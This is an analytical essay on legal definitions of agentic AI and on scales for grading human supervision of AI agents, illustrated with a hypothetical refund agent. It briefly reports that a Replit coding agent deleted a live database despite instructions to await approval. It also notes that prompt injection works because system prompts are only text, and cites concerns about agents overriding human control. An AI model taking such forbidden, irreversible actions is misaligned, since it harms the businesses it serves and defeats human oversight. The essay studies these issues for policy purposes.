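CAIDP's own proposal had a worse gap, however. It required "multiple coordinated AI agents", much like the OECD's description of agentic AI, so it would have excluded the shop's single refund agent in every setting. It handled supervision better, because it joined the capabilities with "or". Working with minimal or no human intervention was one of several ways to qualify, so close supervision alone would not have excluded a system.

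Committee staff called the June definition "neither simple nor broad". They wanted it to be simple so that businesses and courts could tell what it covered without settling technical questions about design, and broad because a later statute can narrow a general term more easily than it can widen one. A durable definition, they wrote, "focuses on what a system does, rather than how it does it". In their own sketch of a definition, one or more agents "autonomously or semi-autonomously" break down tasks, adapt, and select or carry out actions. The word "semi-autonomously" would probably have covered all three of the shop's settings, although the staff defined agentic AI in terms of "agents" without saying what those are.

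The committee instead adopted a replacement that Cabaldon supplied. The text of 2 July, which GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) reproduces beside the struck-out June version, drops "stochastic" and the numbered capabilities. It defines an agentic system as one that can work towards a multistep or abstract goal by dividing it up or delegating it on its own, and by adjusting its behaviour in response to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". The system must also be able to act in the world. The new text omits the words "may include", so what was optional in the June version now reads as a requirement. The definition is also unfinished, as its last example of acting in the world is "operating outside its own".

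### The refund agent under the July text

In setting three, the refund agent is clearly covered because it decides which records to look up, adjusts its next steps based on what it finds, and pays or refuses the refund without asking anyone.

In setting two, the agent does the same work and then stops until a member of staff clicks. On one reading, stopping for a click counts as waiting for consent, which puts the system outside the definition. The shop could then avoid the definition by changing one permission, even though the model, the tools and the refunds stayed the same.

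On other readings, the definition still includes setting two. It covers a system that "can" work this way, and the software can do so whether or not the shop allows it. The phrase about consent also applies to adjusting behaviour, not to acting. If an order number returns no results, the agent may search by the customer's email address without asking anyone, and it needs approval only for the payment. This second argument would not apply to an agent that needed approval for every step.

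It is also unclear whose consent counts. The June text referred to the "user or principal", but the July text mentions only the user, which the bill's list of Civil Code definitions does not define. If the user is the customer who sends in the claim, a click by the shop's staff is not user consent, and setting two is covered after all.

Setting one raises the same doubts. The agent cannot pay, but it chooses its own lookups, and under the July text, using external tools counts as acting in the world. If the definition is read to exclude setting two because a person must approve the result, it must also exclude setting one, where a person makes the decision.

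A separate exclusion would settle few of these cases. It applies to a system that responds only to the user's direct prompts and has neither shell access nor network egress (the ability to send data to other networks). An agent that calls an outside payment service has network egress, so the exclusion would not apply.

The readings that keep setting two inside the definition better fit the committee's aim of making it broad. Still, a business that wanted its system excluded would have a reasonable argument, which would depend on the sort of question about system design that staff had hoped to avoid. Under this bill, the likely result would have been a gap in the inventory. A state agency might have left out an agent that refunds overpaid fees, on the grounds that an official approves each payment. The section of California law that the bill would have amended already avoids this problem for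 automated decision systems by defining them as those used to "assist or replace" human decisions.

A case in the staff analysis suggests that waiting for consent is a poor test. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live company database despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. Judged by its instructions alone, that agent waited for consent. A definition that depends on waiting must specify whether an instruction to wait is enough or whether the runtime must enforce it.

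SB 1106 had no registered opposition, but it never became law. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists it among the bills awaiting a decision that day, and GovBuddy's legislative history gives the result as "Held in committee and under submission". The *Legislative Update* from CSAC, the association of California's counties, explains that these hearings were the last chance for bills to leave the fiscal committees before the session ended on 31 August, which left the held bills "effectively dead". About a quarter of the 854 bills on the two chambers' lists were held. The hearings are formally about cost, though CSAC says many people also see them as a way to reduce the number of bills.

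### Whether official definitions misdescribe the technology

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined eleven documents, including the EU's AI Act and guidance from New Zealand and New South Wales, and concluded that none describes agentic AI precisely enough. They blame this on lawyers and officials drafting the documents without engineers, and they identify four recurring errors.

One error is to confuse agentic AI with a group of agents. A single model that runs in a loop and can write to a live database is highly agentic, they argue, while several models that only exchange messages may do very little. This criticism is convincing, and it applies to the OECD's February paper, though less severely because the OECD has a term for a single agent. The error becomes serious when a law applies duties only to "agentic AI", as CAIDP's proposal for California could have led later statutes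 to do.

Osmond and Jego also object to words such as "reason", "decide" and "plan", because a language model predicts text. They argue that such words lead regulators to govern an imaginary mind and neglect the permissions and code that limit what an agent can do. The Singapore framework of 2026 uses human vocabulary without neglecting those limits. It calls the model the agent's "brain", but also tells organisations to restrict tools, separate reading from writing, and limit access to other systems. Osmond and Jego's own definition also uses human terms, describing agents as "perceiving context" and "planning".

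Third, Osmond and Jego object to the idea that autonomy comes in levels, as in the AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy". They argue that a chatbot becomes an agent through a structural change, when someone puts the model in a loop with tools. They are right about that boundary, but some agents can still be more autonomous than others. The refund agent runs in the same loop in all three settings, which differ in what a person must do before a refund is paid. Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action. Even on that description, autonomy can vary by degree, because a shop can require the step for large refunds and omit it for small ones.

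The last error Osmond and Jego allege concerns memory and learning. New South Wales describes agents as learning continuously, but the underlying model normally stays fixed and the runtime adds stored text to the prompt. The correction is useful, but Osmond and Jego also say that the system "has not changed at all". If the refund agent stores a note that a certain customer's claims are always genuine, it may pay that customer's next claim without checking. A regulator concerned with what the agent does has good reason to treat the stored note as a change to the system.

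*Mind the Gap* is also wrong to say that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its system prompt (the standing instructions), its tool permissions and the code around it. Permissions can block an action, but a system prompt is only text that the model may fail to follow, which is why prompt injection works and why Replit's agent could delete the database.

The choice of documents further weakens the general conclusion. Osmond and Jego's paper is dated 31 March 2026, but it examines a 2020 framework from Singapore, a 2023 framework from NIST and the OECD's general recommendation on AI. All three bodies had published texts specifically about agents in the preceding three months. NIST's January description, which includes a model, scaffolding software and tools, is close to what Osmond and Jego ask for. Two of their eleven documents are an academic working paper and a bank's press release,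 not official definitions.

They offer a replacement definition drawn from six developers' documentation. It mentions tools, multi-step actions and guardrails, and requires that the system act "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set". A shop that has a person approve every refund could argue that its agent does not qualify, as it could have under California's July text.

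## How degrees of human supervision are graded

To apply a phrase such as "minimal human intervention", someone has to be able to say how much intervention is minimal. Engineers have used scales to grade human control of machines since the 1970s, first for underwater robots and later for cars and military vehicles. A law that increased a business's duties as supervision weakened would need such a scale. The main scales are largely consistent at the extremes but differ on the arrangements in between, including the shop's setting two, in which an employee clicks to approve each refund.

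### Ten levels for undersea robots

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Later researchers took up their scale of ten levels, usually in wording close to this:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
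2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts by itself and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
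10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Setting one is level 4 because the agent drafts a decision and a staff member makes the payment. Setting two is level 5. Setting three is level 8 if staff learn about a refund only when they pick it for the sample, or level 7 if the agent reports every case. The shop could create a level 6 version by holding each payment for an hour so staff could cancel it.

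A drawback of basing law on this scale is that its upper and lower levels measure different things. Levels 2 to 6 describe how much say the supervisor has before the agent acts, while levels 7 to 9 describe what the supervisor is told afterwards. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer is no better off at level 7 than at level 9 unless someone reads the report and acts on it.

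The scale also treats a whole job as one decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. It grades each function separately, from manual to fully automatic. In the shop, the agent gathers and analyses the information by itself in every setting. In settings one and two it only suggests a decision, and it makes the payment in settings two and three.

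Grading the functions separately shows that in settings one and two, the employee makes the final decision but depends on the agent for the facts. This is a weakness because if the agent overlooks the extended returns period, the employee may see nothing wrong with its draft.

An early experiment also supports separate grades. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people doing a simulated control task benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves were worse at recovering.

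### Who watches the road

SAE International, a professional body for engineers, sets out the best-known scale in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale has six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. At both levels the driver must watch the road at all times and, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* puts it, be ready to take control "with or without warning".

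At Level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is switched on, including watching the road. The standard calls the person a "fallback-ready user", who may look away but must take over when the system signals them to. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, but only in certain conditions, such as on particular roads, a restriction that Level 5 removes.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most because the system takes over the job of watching for hazards, such as a child running into the road, from the person. A Level 2 car and a Level 3 car might move identically on the same motorway. One of the people behind the standard told SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that they had wanted "a very bright line" between the two levels, and that there was no such thing as "Level 2-Plus".

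The level describes whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at several levels during a single trip. It also depends on the role the design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does. Someone who stops watching the road while using a Level 1 system "still has the role of driver". By the same reasoning, a refund agent's level would stay the same even if the employee approving its refunds didn't read them. This makes the level easy to establish in advance, but it doesn't show whether anyone is paying attention.

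Setting one resembles Level 0, because SAE International does not count systems that only inform or warn the driver as driving automation. Setting two is closest to Level 2, because a person is responsible for checking everything, although a Level 2 driver watches the car continuously and does not approve each turn of the wheel. Setting three resembles Level 4, because nobody is on standby to take over. It would be closer to Level 3 if the agent could hand difficult claims to an employee who had to be available.

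### Adding the task and the surroundings

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) argues that human involvement is only part of what matters in grading autonomy. A washing machine, for example, needs nobody during its cycle, but few people would call it highly autonomous. The framework, developed by a NIST-sponsored group, scores unmanned vehicles and robots on three axes: independence from humans, complexity of the mission and complexity of the environment. The group discussed whether an ant and an unmanned vehicle have the same level of autonomy when both are fully autonomous, and concluded that they might have the same score for independence, but in totally different contexts.

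ALFUS bases the score for independence on several measurements, including the share of the mission during which people interact with the machine. Its reference table runs from 0 to 10. Around level 1, a human makes the decisions, and people interact with the machine for 66–95% of the mission. Around level 4, a human approves decisions, and the share is 36–65%. Around level 7, a human sets only strategic goals, and the share is 6–35%. At level 10, it approaches zero.

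ALFUS is meant for physical machines, although the group was also considering how to apply it to factory software. Suppose the refund agent works on a claim for 60 seconds and the employee in setting two then checks it for another 60. Human interaction takes up half of the time, which matches the band for a human who approves decisions. If the employee clicks after five seconds, the share falls to 5/65, or about 8%, in the band for a machine that receives only strategic goals. A careless check therefore changes the ALFUS rating but not the SAE level.

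The measure can also mislead. If a newer model finishes the same work in 10 seconds and the employee still spends 60 seconds checking it, the human share rises to 60/70, or about 86%. The agent now appears much less autonomous, although neither its work nor the employee's has changed.

Huang and colleagues considered adding the three axis scores together but thought a single index was probably too simple, because different kinds of machines can have the same total. For example, a machine that scores 2 for its mission, 5 for its environment and 8 for independence does a simple job with little human involvement, while one that scores 7, 2 and 6 does a complex job in easy surroundings. Both total 15, as does a machine that scores 5 on every axis. The group also proposed that risk increases with the gap between what a mission requires and what the machine can do, so a highly independent machine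 is not necessarily risky.

### Operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer

Feng, McDonald and Zhang designed their scale for AI agents and based it on the user's role. The research agent in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, whose task is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, leaves the user different powers at each level:

- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans and runs the project. The agent helps when asked, and carries out its own suggestions only if the user accepts them.
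- **Collaborator (level 2).** Both plan and both work. The user can rewrite the plan, keep the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent, or take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may be unable to edit the results directly or take over.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants approval for a consequential action. The user can specify in advance which actions need approval.
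- **Observer (level 5).** The user can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

The agent consults a person at both level 3, where the user is a consultant, and level 4, where the user is an approver. At level 3 it might ask what a finished report should look like, while at level 4 it chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. An approver can reject a bad choice but contributes much less than a consultant to a good one. Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions, and level 1 suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences.

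Setting one is closest to level 2 because the employee can rewrite the draft and makes the payment, though the employee and agent hardly communicate. Setting two is level 4 and setting three is level 5.

A lawmaker who borrowed this scale would need to change its definition of a user. Under the current definition, the user is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. A level 1 agent could then take all its instructions from a program, with no person supervising either of them. The user could also be the customer who sends in the claim, as under California's July text.

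The paper's main claim is that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. This is convincing for reducing autonomy, since a developer can always make a capable agent ask for permission more often. It is less convincing for increasing autonomy, since a weak agent can do sums unattended but will fail at harder tasks without help. An agent also needs skill to ask at the right moment. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how a level 4 agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A permission rule in the runtime avoids this problem for payments, but only because the shop already knows that payments matter.

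### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using their levels in autonomy certificates. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Government agencies, nonprofits or companies could issue certificates, and other developers and agents could read them.

To get a certificate, a developer would give the issuer a working agent for private testing and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would grant the certificate if its own tests agreed with the evidence. Otherwise the developer would have to revise the agent or the case. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and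 the developer would then have to renew it, though the issuer could review minor changes faster.

Certificates could help people decide what to test. Evaluators could focus on long-term planning for agents at levels 4 and 5, and on when and how the agent asks for feedback for those at levels 2 and 3. A developer who combines several agents could also see from their certificates that a group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions.

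The shop example shows a practical problem with the proposal. Suppose the refund agent's developer has a level 4 certificate. Moving the agent from setting two to setting three would exceed the certified level, but that permission is controlled by the shop, not by the developer who holds the certificate. The certificate would constrain the shop only if the runtime blocked the change or the law required the shop to obey the limit.

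The proposed test also fits poorly with the paper's main claim. The tester runs the agent without help and classes it as level 5 if it succeeds. If the agent fails, the tester adds help in stages until it succeeds. The test therefore measures the least help the agent needs, which depends on its capability. A capable refund agent could succeed without help and be classed as level 5, even if its developer had designed it to wait for approval.

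### Where the scales disagree

None of these researchers and engineers had refund agents in mind, so other readers might move some of the placements by a level.

| Scale | Setting one: staff decide and pay | Setting two: staff click to approve | Setting three: the agent decides and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | 4 | 5 | 7 or 8 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, four functions | Gathering and analysing automatic, deciding shared, acting manual | The same, except that acting is automatic after the click | All four automatic |
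| SAE International, 0–5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Huang and colleagues, human independence, 0–10 | About 1 | About 4, or about 7 if the check is very quick | Close to 10 |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, 1–5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Setting two is near the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, among the SAE levels where the driver is still responsible, and one step from the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. The last two placements differ because SAE grades what the person is responsible for, while Feng and colleagues grade how much the person takes part. An employee who approves refunds is responsible for all of them but takes little part in deciding them.

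This matters if a law refers to levels by number. If special duties began at level 4, they would apply in all three settings on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, in settings two and three on Feng and colleagues' scale, and only in setting three on SAE's scale.

### What one number hides

Agreeing on a single scale would not solve the problem, because the levels do not reflect what the reviewer knows. Two shops at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 can supervise their agents very differently. In one, an experienced employee might see the order, the returns policy and the agent's reasons before approving a refund, while in the other a temporary worker might see only an amount and a button.

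It also leaves out much about timing. In setting three, a shop that checks its sample the next morning may correct a wrongful refusal before the customer buys another kettle. A shop that checks every three months probably won't, but both are at level 8. Approval can also come too early, if a person approves a plan before the agent has looked up the order.

Grading is also harder when people review only some of an agent's actions. Suppose the shop requires approval only for refunds above £100, which make up 20 of the day's 400 claims. Those 20 are at level 5 and the other 380 at level 8, giving an average of 7.85, although the agent handles no claim at that level. If the large refunds average £300 and the small ones £20, staff review 5% of the claims but 44% of the money, so whether a lawyer would call this close supervision depends on which percentage they use.

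People also differ in their power to stop or undo what an agent does. An employee may need a manager's signature to overrule the agent but not to approve a refund, which gives the employee a reason to approve. At level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the observer's off-switch stops future actions but does not reverse past ones.

### Whether a coarse scale is good enough

Defenders of simple scales can reply that the law often relies on rough measures. A speed limit doesn't account for a driver's skill, and it is useful partly because everyone can tell what it is. Even the ALFUS group, which listed dozens of measurements, kept a summary scale. It found that engineers and testers needed the detail, but users also needed an easy way to explain their requirements to decision makers. Officials are also willing to use such scales. According to Machine Design's *SAE’s 6 Levels of Self-Driving Cars*,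 the US Department of Transportation and the national road safety agency adopted the SAE levels.

This reply is strongest when a scale covers a single activity. Cars all do roughly the same job and pose similar dangers, so SAE can leave the task out of its levels. AI agents do more varied work, such as issuing refunds, editing software and updating official records. ALFUS includes its other two axes to handle this kind of variety. Carmakers also build the driver's role into each feature, whereas a shop can change its agent's permissions in a moment.

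A law could still draw one clear line for a particular kind of action, such as whether a person must approve a payment before it goes out. Settings one and two would fall on one side and setting three on the other, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent was at level 7 or level 8. Because this line would not distinguish careful review from careless review, the law would need separate requirements for the review itself, including what the reviewer sees, how much time they have and whether they can refuse.

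## The case for rules based on the degree of supervision

A driver is responsible for what a car does because the driver steers it. Reed and colleagues state the general principle that "those who have control can be held responsible for what they control." They argue that an AI agent can break this link between control and responsibility when it makes decisions and carries them out by itself, because existing rules assume that people are in control. People who want legal duties to depend on supervision mostly start from this problem.

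### The control argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Responsibility should follow control.
2. People have less control over an agent when they supervise it less.
3. Legal duties should therefore rise, or move to someone else, as supervision falls.

Ordinary liability law supports the first premise. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, gives the example of a café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open while restocking. A customer falls in, and the owner is liable for negligence because they could have foreseen the accident and shut the hatch. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who hold that an accountable party needs knowledge and control at the same time. The law makes exceptions. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even if they took every reasonable precaution.

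The shop illustrates the second premise, since staff can prevent a wrongful refusal in setting two but can only discover it afterwards in setting three. Reed and colleagues think that an AI that only analyses and presents information, as in setting one, does not change who is responsible, because a person still makes the final decision, at least in theory. With full autonomy, the business also loses much of its ability to predict what will happen. An agent bought from outside may take risks that the business would not, and the explanation it gives for a decision may not be the real reason. The UK financial regulator's Mills Review (2026), which Reed and colleagues quote, raises a similar concern about a potential gap between what AI decides and the regulator's ability to identify a responsible party.

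But a shop can also control an agent by limiting what it can do. A shop in setting three whose runtime blocks any refund above £50 and pays only to the customer's original card may have more control over its losses than a shop in setting two whose employee has 72 seconds for each claim. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that setting limits in advance is also a form of supervision. The law would then have to grade limits as well as approvals, which is harder than checking whether somebody clicked to approve a refund.

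The conclusion also leaves open whether the shop's duties should increase or shift to someone else. If responsibility follows control, as the first premise states, and the shop has given up control, then it seems the shop should be responsible for less. The argument supports increasing the shop's duties only if we add that the shop controlled the decision to let the agent run alone. This is plausible, since an employee had to change a permission before the agent could pay anyone. The shop could then be required to take more care when making that decision, for example by testing the agent and capping its payments.

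Reed and colleagues combine the two answers. They would keep the regulated business primarily responsible but also give duties to developers and other suppliers, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. They object to putting the whole burden on any one party because it would then be liable for things it neither knew about nor controlled.

### Moving liability from the user to the developer

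Interface develops the version in which liability shifts as supervision decreases. It sorts agents into five levels by how broad their functions are, who decides when and how they act, and which tools and environments they can reach. At levels 1 and 2, an agent performs narrow tasks with substantial oversight, and liability stays largely with the user. At level 5, an agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention, and developers and providers bear more of the liability. The brief is less consistent about the middle levels. In its summary, responsibility begins to shift at levels 3 and 4, but in its main text, users are in charge up to level 3 and liability moves away from them at levels 4 and 5.

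The model for this scheme is British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Interface explains it, the "user-in-charge" is not criminally liable for the car's driving while it is in self-driving mode. The manufacturer or software developer is instead responsible for offences that result from "the way the vehicle drives". A 2018 Act protects the user from civil claims. An insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident. Interface suggests similar insurance for AI agents, so that victims could be paid without first having to work out which of several companies was at fault.

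Interface also argues that such a rule would encourage developers to build better controls. If level 5 agents carried a higher standard of care, a developer might prefer to sell a level 3 or 4 agent that asks for approval before making payments. If the law treated every level alike, developers would have less reason to include that feature. This is a good argument as long as the law rewards controls that people can use. If developers could also qualify for the lower standard with an approval button that people have no time to consider before clicking, they would have little reason to build anything better.

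The comparison with cars has limits, several of which Interface acknowledges. British law requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised before they go on the road, but no comparable approval exists for AI agents, so users have to choose them more carefully. When Interface published its brief in April 2025, self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads, so it had little evidence that the liability rules worked.

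A more serious difference is that the shop, not the manufacturer, chooses the level of autonomy. If liability followed control over each refund, the shop could pass its liability to the developer by moving from setting two to setting three. Interface recognises this as a moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the cost. It argues that "neither party" should be "fully off the hook", so users should take care in choosing and overseeing an agent, and developers should build in safeguards and opportunities for oversight. This correction makes the proposal much more convincing, though it no longer shifts liability as cleanly as the car law does.

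### A rule that outlasts the technology

Supporters can also argue that a rule about supervision will last longer than one about how software works. The question of whether a person reviewed a decision makes sense for a program from 1999 and for one from 2026. A legal definition that mentions a particular technique may need rewriting when developers adopt another. This was one of the objections to the word "stochastic" in California's draft.

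The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, provides some evidence for basing rules on supervision. Its definition of an "electronic agent", as worded in a Minnesota bill, covers a computer program used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". The drafters were thinking of online bookshops and of companies whose computers ordered parts from one another, but the definition also fits the refund agent in setting three.

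The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) deliberately took this approach in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting with Guide to Enactment*. The guide explains that the law should not favour any particular technology, so that it remains compatible with unforeseen technologies.

However, a durable definition can be very broad. A script that pays suppliers on the first of every month also runs without review, although it contains no AI and never chooses its own steps. That breadth suits a rule about unsupervised payments, but it would be wasteful in a rule requiring businesses to test for prompt injection, because the script cannot read instructions hidden in a message.

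### Limits on consecutive actions

Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, makes a related argument about the most powerful AI. Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, and criticizes the use of training computation to measure danger. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

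Osogami objects that a measure of training computation leaves out the computation agents perform while running, which gives them much of their reasoning ability. New methods can also produce similar abilities with much less training. Measuring the computation an agent uses while running would not solve the problem. Models differ greatly in how efficiently they run, and an agent may store results for later, so it is unclear where one run ends and another begins. Agents can also work together, sometimes by chance, which makes it harder to tell whose computation produced a decision.

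Osogami proposes a limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person intervening. In conventional research on safe AI, researchers assess whether an action is safe in a particular state of the world. Osogami considers this impractical for catastrophic risks, because nobody can observe the whole state of the world or list the features that would make an action catastrophic. But an agent's developers know which actions it can take, so they can exclude the obviously dangerous ones and study sequences of the rest.

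In its simplest form, the rule allows an agent to take *T* consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk under any normal starting conditions. For instance, a regulator could allow ten actions if sequences of nine had a good record, but would need evidence that sequences of ten were also very low risk before allowing eleven. An agent that reached its limit could stop, or consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

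A developer or deployer would submit the list of actions the agent may take by itself, the limit and the method for counting actions, and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. A regulator would then decide whether to permit the agent's use. Osogami expects this to slow the growth of autonomy and considers that an advantage.

The refund agent takes four actions on the kettle claim: two lookups, a payment and a message to the customer. In setting three, it takes all four without a person. In setting two, the employee clicks after the lookups, so the longest unsupervised sequence is two. With a limit of three unsupervised actions in a row, the shop could use setting two but not setting three. This assumes the count restarts with each claim. If the count runs all day, setting three involves 1,600 consecutive actions for 400 claims. Osogami leaves open which actions should count, and one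 option is to count only those with a tangible effect on the outside world.

The evidence would be difficult to collect. An agent that can choose among ten actions at each step has 10,000 possible sequences of four actions and 100,000 of five. With several hundred steps, testers could examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. They would also learn little from records of ordinary use about rare catastrophic sequences, which are the kind that worry Osogami. Osogami concedes that length does not directly measure risk, but claims that longer sequences allow an agent to achieve more, including more that is dangerous. This supports a limit on length as one safeguard among several, and Osogami accepts that rules based on training computation can remain another.

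Osogami revised the paper in May 2025 and retitled it *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*. The revised version still measures that extent by sequences of actions. The broader title suits its treatment of groups of agents, in which one agent's results feed into another's work. For such a group, the limit applies to the number of actions in the whole network, although Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by accident.

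### The case against building fully autonomous agents

The strictest proposal is to keep the least supervised agents from existing at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control a user gives up, the more risks arise for people. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. They place agents on five levels according to what the model controls:

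- **Simple processor:** the model's output does not affect how the program runs.
- **Router:** the model chooses between paths that a person has written.
- **Tool call:** the model chooses which tool to use and what information to give it.
- **Multi-step agent:** the model also decides what to do next and whether to continue.
- **Fully autonomous agent:** the model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports to see how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency. They found both benefits and risks for efficiency and assistance, but increasing risks for privacy, safety and security. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code could create a security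 breach that its developers never anticipated, or override human control. Mitchell and colleagues found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy to offset these dangers.

Another cited example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the mistake. The example strongly supports human supervision, but the people involved had a second source of information, which an employee who sees only an agent's summary of a refund claim lacks.

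The review is a reasoned survey of possible harms, so it cannot show how much harm occurs at each level. Some people argue that full autonomy would have a benefit, because artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can, would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone develops such AI, people should still keep some control over it. This is reasonable but doesn't establish how much control is enough.

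The paper's levels also do not measure supervision directly. The refund agent is a multi-step agent in all three settings, because the developer decides which tools exist and the model decides which to use and when. A coding agent writes and runs code even if a programmer approves every command, so the description of the top level, taken literally, would cover coding agents that programmers already use every day. The paper's full definition is narrower, since it requires that the agent can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent might therefore fall outside the ban if its runtime confines it to one folder. This makes the proposal easier to defend, because its target is an agent that people cannot reliably confine, whether or not someone is watching.

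Two of the four researchers, writing with another researcher in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), have since concluded that asking people to supervise is insufficient. The three object that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people follow an agent's work, and deployers to train and rotate the people who oversee it. A law based on supervision could address this by making companies responsible for the conditions in which people supervise.

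### Laws that already depend on human involvement

Policymakers may not need new legislation to encourage supervision. Cihon argued in *Chilling autonomy* (2024) that they could use existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime to steer developers towards agents that allow appropriate human oversight. Some laws go further and make human involvement part of the legal test, but they do so for different purposes, and not all of them support the control argument.

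Contract law offers the least support for basing rules on the degree of supervision. Under the Utah Code's *Automated transaction* (2026), which enacts the 1999 model statute, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The absence of review identifies the type of transaction, but the rule is meant to make the contract as valid as any other.

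UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) has a similar purpose. It defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes those actions to whoever uses the system to carry them out, even if the outcome was unexpected. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the aim is to avoid having two sets of rules depending on whether a person was involved. These laws show that legislators can define a system by the absence of human review, but not that businesses should have greater duties when nobody reviews what a system does.

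Data protection law comes much closer to the control argument. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's highest court read this wording broadly in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, and the UK kept the same article after leaving the EU. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), points out that under these rules human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and that the organisation must also provide human review on request when a decision is solely automated.

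The UK has since changed this regime. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The rules still depend on human involvement, but they are now less strict when there is none. A legislature that bases its rules on supervision therefore still has to decide how strict the resulting duties should be.

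Part 5 of the Act, *Data protection and privacy*, sets out those safeguards. An organisation must tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Part 5 also allows a minister to specify by regulation cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. In *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, the law firm Kennedys advises organisations to document their human review and watch for such regulations.

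California's privacy rules on automated decision-making technology use a similar trigger. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions. "Substantially replace" means that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". A person's involvement counts only if they understand how to use the output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The rules give people rights over significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing and jobs. Because the test includes the reviewer's knowledge and authority, it avoids the main weakness of a simple 1-to-10 scale, although a regulator still has to find out what the reviewer does in practice.

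China's Implementation Opinions of May 2026 divide decisions into three classes, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates as "decisions reserved exclusively for users", "decisions requiring user authorization" and "autonomous agent decisions". Users must keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and the final authority over them, and the agent must not exceed what users have authorised. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between the classes but do not list which decisions belong in each, so later rules or individual companies would have to do that.

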